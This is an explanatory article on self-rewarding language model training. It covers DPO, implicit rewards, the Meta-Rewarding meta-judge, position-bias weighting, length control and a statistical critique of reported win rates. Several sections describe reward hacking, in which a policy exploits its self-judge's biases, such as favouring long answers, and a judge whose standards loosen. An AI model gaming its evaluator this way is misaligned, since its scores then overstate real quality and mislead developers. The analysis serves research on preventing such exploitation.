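# Keeping a self-judging language model's judgment reliable: meta-judging, consistency regularization and temporal anchoring

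## Why can a model that judges its own answers become an unreliable judge?

A large language model produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Training on a large amount of general text makes it fluent but not reliably helpful, so developers train it further on preferences. An annotator marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic form of this training, developers first train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

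Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and a reward model that developers train once and then freeze cannot improve along with the language model. Self-rewarding training is meant to avoid both limits by using the language model as the annotator. The model answers prompts, judges its own answers and learns from the resulting preferences. One full round of this is called an iteration, and developers usually run several. The same network is called the policy (or, in some papers, the actor) when it produces answers and the self-judge when it evaluates them.

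Policy and self-judge share one set of weights, and nobody outside the loop checks the verdicts. A mistaken verdict becomes training data for the next model, which then judges in its turn. If the mistakes lean in one direction, the policy can raise its score by catering to them. Exploitation, or reward hacking, means a rise in the judge's score without a matching rise in real quality. In a survey of the problem, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the discrepancy as a proxy gap:

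$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $r^{*}$ is the quality developers want, and $\tilde r$ is the score that training uses instead. The paper's own definition of reward hacking is stricter, since it requires true quality to fall while the score rises. Under either definition, showing exploitation requires measuring both the score and the quality.

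### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University introduced the loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024). They started with Llama 2 70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations in which people had ranked the answers. One set, of 3,200 examples, taught the model to follow instructions. The other, of 1,630, taught it to judge, and each example paired a prompt and an answer with a written assessment that included a score. A model trained only on the instruction examples generated these assessments, and the researchers kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The paper calls the base model M0 and the fine-tuned model M1.

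From M1 onwards, each iteration runs through the same steps:

1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of the seed examples.
2. The current model samples four different answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer out of five, three times over, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Together they form a preference pair. If the two scores are equal, the pair drops out.
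5. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, turns the current model into the next one.

M1's verdicts supplied 3,964 pairs for training M2, and M2's verdicts supplied 6,942 for M3.

The scoring rubric is additive. An answer earns one point for relevance, a second for covering a substantial part of the question and a third for dealing usefully with its basic elements. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organized and written in the voice of an AI assistant, and a fifth for being expert, suited to the question and free of anything superfluous. The judge writes a short justification and then the total. The rubric's wording had a large effect on agreement with human annotators. Before any judge training, the model put pairs of answers in the same order as the annotators 65.1% of the time with the additive rubric.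 With another five-point scale, which described each score as a separate category, the same model agreed with them 26.6% of the time, and its scores correlated negatively with the human rankings.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Pairs ordered as humans ordered them | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

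These figures are old, but they explain why the method attracted attention. (The paper gives no unit for length.) The win rate doubled in two rounds of self-judged training. When GPT-4 compared their answers directly, M3 beat M2 on 47.7% of prompts and lost on 12.5%. Three of the paper's authors, blind to which model had written each answer, compared answers to 50 prompts, and later iterations did better against the baseline there too. The model's agreement with human rankings also rose, although the new training pairs contained no judging examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better is also better at following the instruction to judge.

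The gain in judging may not carry over to the loop. The human rankings used to test the judge covered answers written by people, but in the loop it scores the model's own answers, so the test is only weak evidence of its accuracy there. The judge also did not improve on every measure. Among the answers it gave a perfect five, the share that humans had also ranked highest fell from 44.3% at M2 to 43.2% at M3.

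While the win rate rose between M1 and M3, accuracy fell from 57.51 to 53.13 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 60.27 to 57.70 on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. The researchers had partly expected this because their training prompts had little to do with such tasks. Mathematics gained least from the method, a weakness that *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes in earlier self-rewarding work. Answers also became 2.3 times as long, which Yuan and colleagues name as a possible factor in the win rates. They leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their loop.

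### DPO and the implicit reward

How a judge's error enters the model depends on the training step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective: make the reward high, but pay a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before preference training. For any reward function $r$, the best policy under that objective satisfies

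$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi_r(y\mid x)$ is the probability that this best policy gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model. The positive number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes departures from the reference. The term $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer and is therefore very costly to estimate, but it depends on the prompt alone. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ cancels in that difference, which leaves a loss that needs no separate reward model:

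$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The loss is an average over all $|\mathcal{D}|$ pairs. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with weights $\theta$, and the ratio $\rho_\theta$ is the probability it gives an answer divided by the probability the reference model gives it. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

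When training begins, the policy and reference are usually identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for a pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some updates the policy makes the chosen answer 7.4 times as likely as the reference does (a logarithm of 2) and the rejected answer 0.37 times as likely (a logarithm of −1). With $\beta = 0.1$, the value inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, and the loss drops to about 0.55. The formula does not include the judge's confidence, so it treats a pair the judge found nearly tied the same way as one with an obvious winner.

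Each of the two terms inside $\sigma$ is an implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer is under the current model than under the reference model. DPO fits a reward model, a point that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as often misunderstood, and researchers can use that reward model as a judge. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They took a model already trained with DPO on human preferences, sampled several answers per prompt, labelled the answer with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and ran DPO again.

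Yuan and colleagues instead used a prompted judge, a model asked in words to assess an answer. Such a judge may score one answer at a time or, as in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), pick the better of two. It can write out its reasons for a person to read, but it works only as well as the model understands the rubric, and its whole-number scores often tie. An implicit reward needs only the probabilities that two models assign to an answer, with no rubric or generated text, and its scores hardly ever tie. However, it gives no reasons, and because $Z(x)$ has dropped out, it can only compare answers to the same prompt.

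For small models, a prompted judge may work less well than the implicit reward. Wang, He and colleagues (*CREAM*, 2024) worked with Llama models of about 7 billion parameters and found that average performance began to fall in the first round of training on prompted verdicts. They preferred the implicit reward, which they regard as better suited to the training objective. But their labelling rule picks, for every pair, the label that minimises the DPO loss for the current model, so the labels match whatever leaning the model already has. Even with their improved method, the judges ordered at most about 70% of test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

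### Four ways the loop goes wrong

Suppose a self-judge consistently scores long answers a little higher than their content deserves. Chosen answers will then be longer on average than rejected ones, DPO will make long answers more likely, and the next iteration will draw its candidates from a wordier policy. The effect accumulates even though the bias stays the same. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses the term "length explosion" for the result when the loop simply pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Implicit rewards have the same bias. In the first batch of pairs that Chen and colleagues labelled with them, the chosen answer was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. Subtracting a small penalty per character from the reward brought the average difference to −21 characters. They trace the bias to human annotators, who tend to favour wordier answers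 and so probably introduced it into the original preference data. A longer answer can be a better one, so growth in length is exploitation only when the score rises by more than the added text is worth.

Judge drift is a change in the judge's standards or biases from one iteration to the next. The policy and the judge are the same network, so every update to the policy also changes the judge. This can improve the judge, as Yuan and colleagues' agreement figures suggest, or make it worse. The clearest measurement of a judge getting worse comes from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, whose experiments trained the judge directly using a meta-judge, a model that compares two judgments of the same answer. Successive judges scored answers from one unchanged model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two iterations of judge training. The model producing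 the answers had not improved, so the judges' standard must have loosened. A judge that gives nearly every answer close to full marks has little room to separate good answers from better ones, and the paper lists this saturation among its limitations. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes a related danger, in which the evaluator and policy adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots.

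The loop also picks a winner even when the answers may be equally good. It takes the best and worst of a handful of answers however close their scores are, and discards a pair only if the scores tie exactly. Averaging several scores makes exact ties rarer, but partly by turning random variation into a preference: two equally good answers that average 4.33 and 4.00 become chosen and rejected. An implicit reward has so many decimal places that it will rank almost any two answers. This is the central criticism in the *CREAM* paper, where Wang and colleagues argue that forcing the model to distinguish answers of similar quality produces noisy labels, that training treats those labels as certain, and that the errors build up over iterations. When they extended runs to M6, the model degenerated without a safeguard. Discarding more ties would shrink the training data, which can already be small.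 When Yuan and colleagues left out the seed examples of judging, scores typically converged on 4, and the first round yielded only 541 usable pairs.

Training can stall even when every verdict is right. For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how the weights change, is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

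The factor with $\sigma$ is a weight between 0 and 1, larger when the implicit reward contradicts the label. The bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. If the two answers are nearly alike, their gradients nearly cancel, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, the size of the bracket is at most $C\,\lVert h_w - h_l\rVert$, where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers. $C$ depends on the pair, so the bound forces the update towards zero only if $C$ does not grow as the answers converge.

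In their experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the representations did converge, and the gap between the quality scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. They attribute this to the loss of variety that preference training tends to cause. Some of the narrowing may reflect improvement, since the gap also shrinks when a model's worst answers get better. But as the real difference in quality shrinks, the judge more often has to choose between nearly equal answers, and random variation in the scores decides more of its verdicts.

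The main remedies address different problems. A meta-judge is meant to correct the judge's fixed biases before the policy exploits them. Consistency regularization gives less weight to forced choices and to rankings that drift between iterations. Temporal anchoring keeps chosen and rejected answers distinct by comparing new answers with those of an earlier model.

### What the benchmarks measure

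Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a few standard tests. One of these, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 prompts, mostly everyday questions like those people ask chatbots. A GPT-4 model compares each of the tested model's answers with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. The length-controlled win rate is a statistical estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were no longer than GPT-4 Turbo's.

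Correcting win rates for answer length can reverse a ranking. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports two versions of the same self-rewarding model after four iterations, one trained without length control and one with strong length control. The version without it had a higher plain win rate (36.11% against 31.95%) but a lower corrected one (34.68% against 35.83%). The win rates that Yuan and colleagues published in January 2024 were uncorrected, and their model's answers had more than doubled in length.

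Arena-Hard also relies on a GPT-4 judge, but its prompts are harder. They come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between competing models' answers, and were selected for qualities such as complexity and the need for problem-solving. According to *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Arena-Hard correlates more closely with those votes than any other popular benchmark of open-ended answers. Arena-Hard scores for the paper's 8-billion-parameter models have a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so a one-point gain between iterations is weak evidence of improvement.

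*RewardBench* (2024) tests the judge rather than the policy. It counts how often a reward model or prompted judge prefers the answer known to be better in a pair. This measures reliability more directly, but the pairs are fixed and don't come from the judge's own policy. A judge can do well on them and still misjudge the answers its policy has learned to produce, which is where exploitation would occur.

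A win rate scored by another language model does not directly measure exploitation. The second judge, which compares the policy's answers with a baseline, is also a proxy. If GPT-4 and the self-judge both favor long or confident-sounding answers, answers that exploit the self-judge will also win more comparisons. A rising win rate can therefore reflect real improvement, growing exploitation, or both. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model for the training reward and another for the final evaluation may require deeper analysis than they provide. They also used an outside judge during training. To decide when to stop each DPO run, they had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare answers from successive checkpoints, using AlpacaEval's evaluation prompt format.

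Direct evidence would come from comparing the self-judge's scores with an independent measure of quality, on the same answers across training iterations. This is easiest for problems with checkable solutions, where a researcher can compute the judge-truth gap (the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct) and see whether it widens during training.

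## How does a meta-judge train the judge?

In the loop that Yuan and colleagues introduced, every preference pair consists of two answers, so the judge changes between iterations only because it shares its weights with the policy. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a July 2024 paper from Meta, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University, starts from the hypothesis that this is a major limitation. If judging does not improve, further training on the verdicts may soon stop helping, or the policy may learn to exploit the judge's errors. The researchers therefore added a second kind of preference pair, made of two judgments of the same answer, and trained the model on both kinds.

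The meta-judge is the same model with a different prompt, and it decides which of the two judgments is better. The prompt contains the question, the answer, both judgments and the five-point rubric. It instructs the model to choose the more accurate judgment, considering how well each one follows the rubric, evaluates the answer and applies the criteria consistently. The model writes out its reasoning before it chooses.

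Researchers also use meta-judges outside training. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, describes a three-stage pipeline that filters and audits the judgments of several models. Meta-Rewarding instead turns the meta-judge's comparisons into training data for the judge. This step uses no outside information, and the meta-judge gets no training pairs of its own. The method works only if the model can already pick the more accurate of two judgments more often than chance.

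### Sampling answers and judgments

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it only on the judging examples from Yuan and colleagues' work. They also reused 20,000 prompts from that work, drawing 5,000 for each iteration.

The model samples seven answers to each prompt and judges every answer 11 times. Sampling is partly random, so the 11 judgments differ in their reasoning and often in their scores. A program extracts the scores and discards any judgment whose score is unreadable or outside the five-point scale. The answer's score is the average of the remaining scores. In early experiments for Meta-Rewarding, 11 judgments per answer gave the best correlation with human verdicts, and more judgments did not improve it.

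One iteration produces nearly 35,000 distinct answers and about 385,000 judgments. The answer pairs are chosen by average score, and the answers sent to the meta-judge by the spread of their scores.

For each prompt, the method selects the answer whose scores have the highest variance. An answer that receives a 4 eleven times has a variance of 0. One that receives six 5s and five 2s has an average of about 3.6 and a variance of about 2.2, so the method would select it over the first. The researchers treat high variance as a sign of uncertainty and want to train the judge where it is least certain. However, this method can miss errors that the judge makes consistently. If the judge gives a long, empty answer a 5 every time, the variance is 0, and that answer will supply judge training data only if the other six answers also have zero variance.

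### Comparing judgments in both orders

The meta-judge compares every pair of judgments of the selected answer twice, with the order reversed the second time. Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, so this takes 110 comparisons per prompt and up to 550,000 per iteration, more than the number of judgments the judge writes.

The second comparison is there because of position bias, a tendency to favour whichever item comes first (or second) in the prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, measured it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asking several models which answer was better, with the answers shown in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 only 23.8%. These are old models, and the test was hard because the two answers were so similar, but a meta-judge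 faces a similar difficulty when it compares two judgments that one model has made of the same answer.

Zheng and colleagues suggested counting a win only when an item wins in both orders, and otherwise calling the comparison a tie. Meta-Rewarding keeps both verdicts but weights them by position. Let $\text{win}_{1\text{st}}$ be the total number of comparisons won by the judgment shown first, and $\text{win}_{2\text{nd}}$ the number won by the judgment shown second. The weights are

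$$\omega_1 = \frac{\text{win}_{2\text{nd}}}{\text{win}_{1\text{st}} + \text{win}_{2\text{nd}}}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{\text{win}_{1\text{st}}}{\text{win}_{1\text{st}} + \text{win}_{2\text{nd}}}.$$

A win has weight $\omega_1$ if the winning answer was shown first and $\omega_2$ if it was shown second. Suppose the first answer wins 60 comparisons and the second wins 40. Then $\omega_1 = 0.4$ and $\omega_2 = 0.6$, so a win from the favoured position counts for less. Both positions now contribute the same total weight, since $60 \times 0.4 = 40 \times 0.6 = 24$. A 60–40 split is realistic, as three language-model judges in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) picked the first answer in 61% to 66% of comparisons.

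The next step collects the weighted wins in a table called the battle matrix. Let $f_{mn}$ be 1 if judgment $m$ beats judgment $n$ when $m$ comes first, and 0 otherwise. Let $s_{mn}$ be the same for the comparison in which $m$ comes second. The entry for $m$ against $n$ is

$$B_{mn} = \omega_1 f_{mn} + \omega_2 s_{mn}.$$

A tie, or a verdict that the program cannot read, adds nothing to either judgment.

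Finally, the method gives each judgment a score $\varepsilon_m$ by solving a maximum-likelihood problem, that is, by finding the scores under which the recorded wins are most probable:

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\; \sum_{m \neq n} B_{mn}\, \log \sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

Here $\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$ is the probability that $m$ beats $n$ under the same Bradley–Terry model that DPO uses. The researchers call $\varepsilon_m$ an Elo score, after the chess rating system. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for evaluation with language-model judges, multiplies such scores by $400/\log 10$, or about 174, to put them on the Elo scale. Meta-Rewarding does not need this conversion, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged.

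### A worked example

Suppose the selected answer has only three valid judgments. Judgment P gives it a 3, Q gives it a 4 and R gives it a 5. The position weights are 0.4 and 0.6, as above, and the meta-judge makes six comparisons:

| Shown first | Shown second | Winner | Added to the battle matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | P | 0.4 to $B_{PQ}$ |
| Q | P | P | 0.6 to $B_{PQ}$ |
| Q | R | Q | 0.4 to $B_{QR}$ |
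| R | Q | Q | 0.6 to $B_{QR}$ |
| P | R | P | 0.4 to $B_{PR}$ |
| R | P | R | 0.4 to $B_{RP}$ |

P beats Q in both orders, and Q beats R in both orders, so $B_{PQ}$ and $B_{QR}$ are both 1. Between P and R, the verdict flips with the order, because the meta-judge picks whichever comes first. Each of the two gets 0.4. The quantity to maximise is

$$\log\sigma(\varepsilon_P - \varepsilon_Q) + \log\sigma(\varepsilon_Q - \varepsilon_R) + 0.4\log\sigma(\varepsilon_P - \varepsilon_R) + 0.4\log\sigma(\varepsilon_R - \varepsilon_P).$$

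Exchanging P and R leaves the sum of the last two terms unchanged, so the flipped verdict favours neither judgment. It still moves the scores of P and R closer together, because that sum is largest when the two scores are equal. If the scores must sum to zero, the solution is about 0.91 for P, 0 for Q and −0.91 for R. P ranks first and R last, even though their direct comparison was undecided, because P beat Q and Q beat R.

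The example also shows that the position weights have little effect once the meta-judge has seen both orders. A judgment that wins both times gets both weights, which always sum to 1 (here $0.4 + 0.6$), and a flipped verdict always adds the same amount to each side. If one verdict is a tie or unreadable, the winner of the other comes out ahead, and the weights set only the margin. If the last verdict in the table were unreadable, P would get 0.4 and R would get 0. Most of the correction for position bias therefore comes from swapping the order, and the result is close to Zheng and colleagues' rule of treating a flipped verdict as a tie.

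*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for judges that compare answers, swapping the answers and averaging over both orders removes the preference for a position but also shrinks the fitted differences in quality. For items of nearly equal quality, it multiplies these differences by about $1 - D^2$, where $D$ is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good items minus the probability that it picks the second. If the judge picks the first item 60% of the time, $D$ is 0.2 and the factor is 0.96, which hardly matters. If it picks the first item 90% of the time, $D$ is 0.8 and the factor falls to 0.36.

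Shrinking all the scores uniformly would not change which judgment ranks first or last. The greater danger for Meta-Rewarding is that a strongly biased meta-judge reverses most of its verdicts when the order is swapped, so that a few consistent verdicts decide the ranking. Liu and colleagues propose estimating each judge's position effect together with the scores. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes a 1977 version of this idea, which multiplies the strength of the item presented first by a constant. For a judge that picks the first of two equally good items 60% of the time, the constant would be 1.5.

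### When one judgment wins every battle

Suppose P had also beaten R in both orders. P would then have won all its battles, and raising its score would always make the results more probable. If P is one point above Q and Q is one point above R, the sum of the logarithms is about −0.75. With gaps of five points the sum is about −0.013, and with gaps of ten it is about −0.0001. The sum keeps getting closer to 0 without reaching it, so no finite set of scores is best.

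Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, restate the general condition, which goes back to work by Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957. For every division of the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. In the original example, R's one win over P was enough to meet this condition. Without that win, a program will still return a number for each score, but the number depends on when the program stops.

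Butler and Whelan deal with such cases by replacing the infinite scores with an ordering. They draw an arrow from each winner to the loser. If a path of arrows leads from P to R but none leads back, P ranks above R, and the fitted probability that P beats R is 1. This ordering is enough for Meta-Rewarding, which uses it only to pick the highest- and lowest-ranked judgments.

### From the ranking to a preference pair

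The judgment with the highest Elo score becomes the chosen one and the judgment with the lowest becomes the rejected one, with ties broken at random. In the example, P is chosen, R is rejected and Q is not used. The 110 comparisons for one prompt therefore yield at most one preference pair.

DPO then works on judgments as it does on answers. The prompt $x$ is the complete judging prompt, including the rubric, the user's question and the answer. The chosen output $y_w$ is the full text of judgment P, including its justification and score of 3, and the rejected output $y_l$ is the full text of R, including its score of 5. Training makes P's text more likely relative to R's. Nobody supplies a correct score for the answer, so the judge learns to be stricter here only because the meta-judge favoured the stricter judgment. If the meta-judge had leaned towards generous judgments, the same step would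 have made the judge more lenient.

In an iteration that trains the judge, DPO uses the answer pairs and the judgment pairs together. The resulting model takes over all three roles in the next iteration. No pairs train the meta-judge role directly, but it still changes because all three roles share the same weights.

### Length control

To keep answers from growing longer with each iteration, Meta-Rewarding can pass over the answer with the highest score in favour of a shorter one that scored nearly as well. A number $\rho$ between 0 and 1 sets how close the scores must be. If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, the top quality tier contains every answer whose score lies in the range

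$$[(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}].$$

The shortest answer in this tier becomes the chosen one. The bottom tier is the range

$$[S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}],$$

and its longest answer becomes the rejected one. With $\rho = 0$, the rule simply picks the highest and lowest scores.

Here is an invented set of seven answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Average score | Length in characters |
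|---|---|---|
| a | 4.5 | 2,600 |
| b | 4.2 | 2,100 |
| c | 3.8 | 1,500 |
| d | 3.5 | 1,900 |
| e | 3.2 | 2,400 |
| f | 2.9 | 1,300 |
| g | 2.5 | 1,100 |

Without length control, answer a is chosen and answer g is rejected, and a is 1,500 characters longer than g. With $\rho = 0.4$, the top tier starts at $0.6 \times 4.5 + 0.4 \times 2.5 = 3.7$ and contains a, b and c. The bottom tier ends at $0.6 \times 2.5 + 0.4 \times 4.5 = 3.3$ and contains e, f and g. The rule now picks c as the chosen answer and e as the rejected one, and c is 900 characters shorter than e.

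However, the gap between their scores has shrunk from 2.0 to 0.6. In general, the rule guarantees a gap of only $(1 - 2\rho)(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$. At $\rho = 0.4$ this is a fifth of the full range, and above $\rho = 0.5$ the tiers overlap, so the chosen answer could have the lower score. Length control thus reduces one of the judge's biases but produces more close pairs, where random variation can determine the label.

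In the experiments, the model's answers averaged 2,064 characters after three iterations. A fourth iteration with $\rho = 0$ raised the average to 2,212, while one with $\rho = 0.4$ lowered it to 2,003. On the self-rewarding model used for comparison, the researchers also tried the cruder method of discarding every pair whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters. That model's length-controlled win rate after four iterations was 32.90% with this method and 35.49% with quality tiers at $\rho = 0.1$.

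The meta-judge has a length bias too, and the judgments it preferred were longer on average than those it rejected. Here the researchers used a simple cut-off, dropping any pair whose chosen judgment was longer than 1,100 characters in the first iteration or 1,000 in the second. (The unit is inferred from the paper's limits for answers, which are in characters.) Unlike the quality tiers, this filter never changes the winner to a shorter judgment. For example, it keeps a pair with a chosen judgment of 900 characters and a rejected one of 500, so training on that pair still rewards the longer judgment.

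### The training schedule

The judge learns from judgment pairs in the first two iterations only:

| Iteration | Starting model | Training pairs | $\rho$ for answers | Longest chosen judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Answers and judgments | 0 | 1,100 |
| 2 | M1 | Answers and judgments | 0.32 | 1,000 |
| 3 | M2 | Answers only | 0.32 | – |
| 4 | M3 | Answers only | 0.4 | – |

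In the first iteration, the researchers used the 2,500-character limit for answers instead of quality tiers. They stopped training the judge after the second iteration because the meta-judge's biases had become a problem. In iterations 3 and 4, the model still scores its own answers, and its judging can still change as its weights change, but it no longer trains on pairs of better and worse judgments.

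The loop needs no new human labels, but the researchers still had to choose $\rho$, the length limits and which version of the model to keep for each iteration. They ran DPO for ten passes over the data each time and kept the model from the sixth pass in the first iteration, the fourth pass in the second, and the second pass in the last two.

These settings complicate the comparison with ordinary self-rewarding training. The self-rewarding baseline used the same length-control mechanism, but with $\rho = 0$ for the first three iterations and 0.1 for the fourth. The two models therefore differ both in whether a meta-judge trained the judge and in how strongly training favoured short answers, and a difference between their win rates could come from either.

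## Did meta-rewarding make the judge better?

The case for Meta-Rewarding is that training with a meta-judge makes the judge more accurate, and that a more accurate judge produces a better policy. The researchers tested the policy by measuring win rates, and the judge by comparing its rankings with those of GPT-4 and human annotators. The win rates support the method more clearly than the rankings do.

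The control was a self-rewarding run in the same setup, with length control but no judgment pairs. In the tables below, "starting model" means Llama-3-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on judging examples.

### Win rates

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.47% | 25.47% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
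| M1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| M2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| M3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| M4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* measures its headline gains from the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-controlled win rate of 22.92% on AlpacaEval 2 and scored 20.6% on Arena-Hard. Fine-tuning on judging examples, done before any self-judged training, accounts for 2.6 points of the AlpacaEval 2 gain and 3.6 points of the Arena-Hard gain.

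On AlpacaEval 2, the meta-rewarding model led the control by only 0.58 points after three iterations but finished 3.95 points ahead. Most of the final lead therefore appeared in the last iteration, which trained on answer pairs alone. The two runs also used different length-control settings in that iteration ($\rho = 0.4$ for meta-rewarding and 0.1 for the control). Raising the control's setting to 0.3 lifted its score only to 35.83%, so stricter length control in the last iteration probably doesn't explain the whole lead. However, the researchers did not try 0.4 on the control, and the runs had already used different settings in iterations 2 and 3.

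The paper gives no confidence intervals for AlpacaEval 2. If each of the 805 comparisons were an independent win or loss, the 4.08-point difference between the two plain win rates (39.45% and 35.37%) would have a margin of error of roughly 4.7 points. The true margin is probably smaller because both models answered the same prompts. The lead may well be real, but it is too small for a single pair of runs to establish.

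On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals at iteration 4 run from 26.8% to 31.2% for meta-rewarding and from 25.3% to 29.5% for the control. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but the 1.8-point gap is well within its margin of error of about 3 points. The control was ahead at iteration 3.

Iteration 1 is the cleanest comparison because the two runs differed mainly in the judgment pairs. Both used $\rho = 0$ and the same 2,500-character limit on chosen answers, though the researchers kept the model from the sixth pass over the data in one run and from the fifth in the other. Meta-rewarding led by 0.92 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.9 on Arena-Hard.

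Two other results favour the method. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, meta-rewarding raised the first-turn score from 8.319 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 8.738 at iteration 4, while the second-turn score fell from 7.911 to 7.838. The control ended at 8.381 and 7.675. The second result comes from a model trained on answer pairs chosen by Starling-RM-34B, a larger, external reward model with 34 billion parameters. After one iteration, the trained model won 24.63% on AlpacaEval 2, less than the starting model, perhaps because Starling favours long answers.

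### Agreement with GPT-4

The first test measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4 on a fixed set of answer pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared them in both orders. The researchers kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict twice, and counted a tie as half an agreement. At iteration 4, agreement with GPT-4 was 57.44% for the meta-rewarding judge and 52.97% for the control's judge.

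With 170 pairs, the standard error of the first figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.574 \times 0.426}{170}} \approx 0.038,$$

or 3.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is therefore about 7.4 points either way, and the interval runs from 50% to 65%. Its lower end is what guessing would achieve. If the two results were independent, their difference of 4.5 points would have a margin of about 10.6 points.

A paired test could be more sensitive because both judges ranked the same pairs, but the difference amounts to fewer than eight pairs. It would be statistically significant only if the judges disagreed on no more than about 15 of the 170, and such close agreement is unlikely between two judges whose accuracy is so close to chance. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 55.95% on this evaluation without any judge training, 1.5 points less than the final meta-rewarding judge.

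The second test is closer to what the judge does during training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt, and each judge picked the best and worst. GPT-4 then compared those two. The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed, with ties removed:

| Judge | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.51% | 73.51% | – |
| M1 | 59.59% | 68.75% | 9.16 |
| M2 | 60.00% | 72.34% | 12.34 |
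| M3 | 72.68% | 76.80% | 4.12 |
| M4 | 78.42% | 79.33% | 0.91 |

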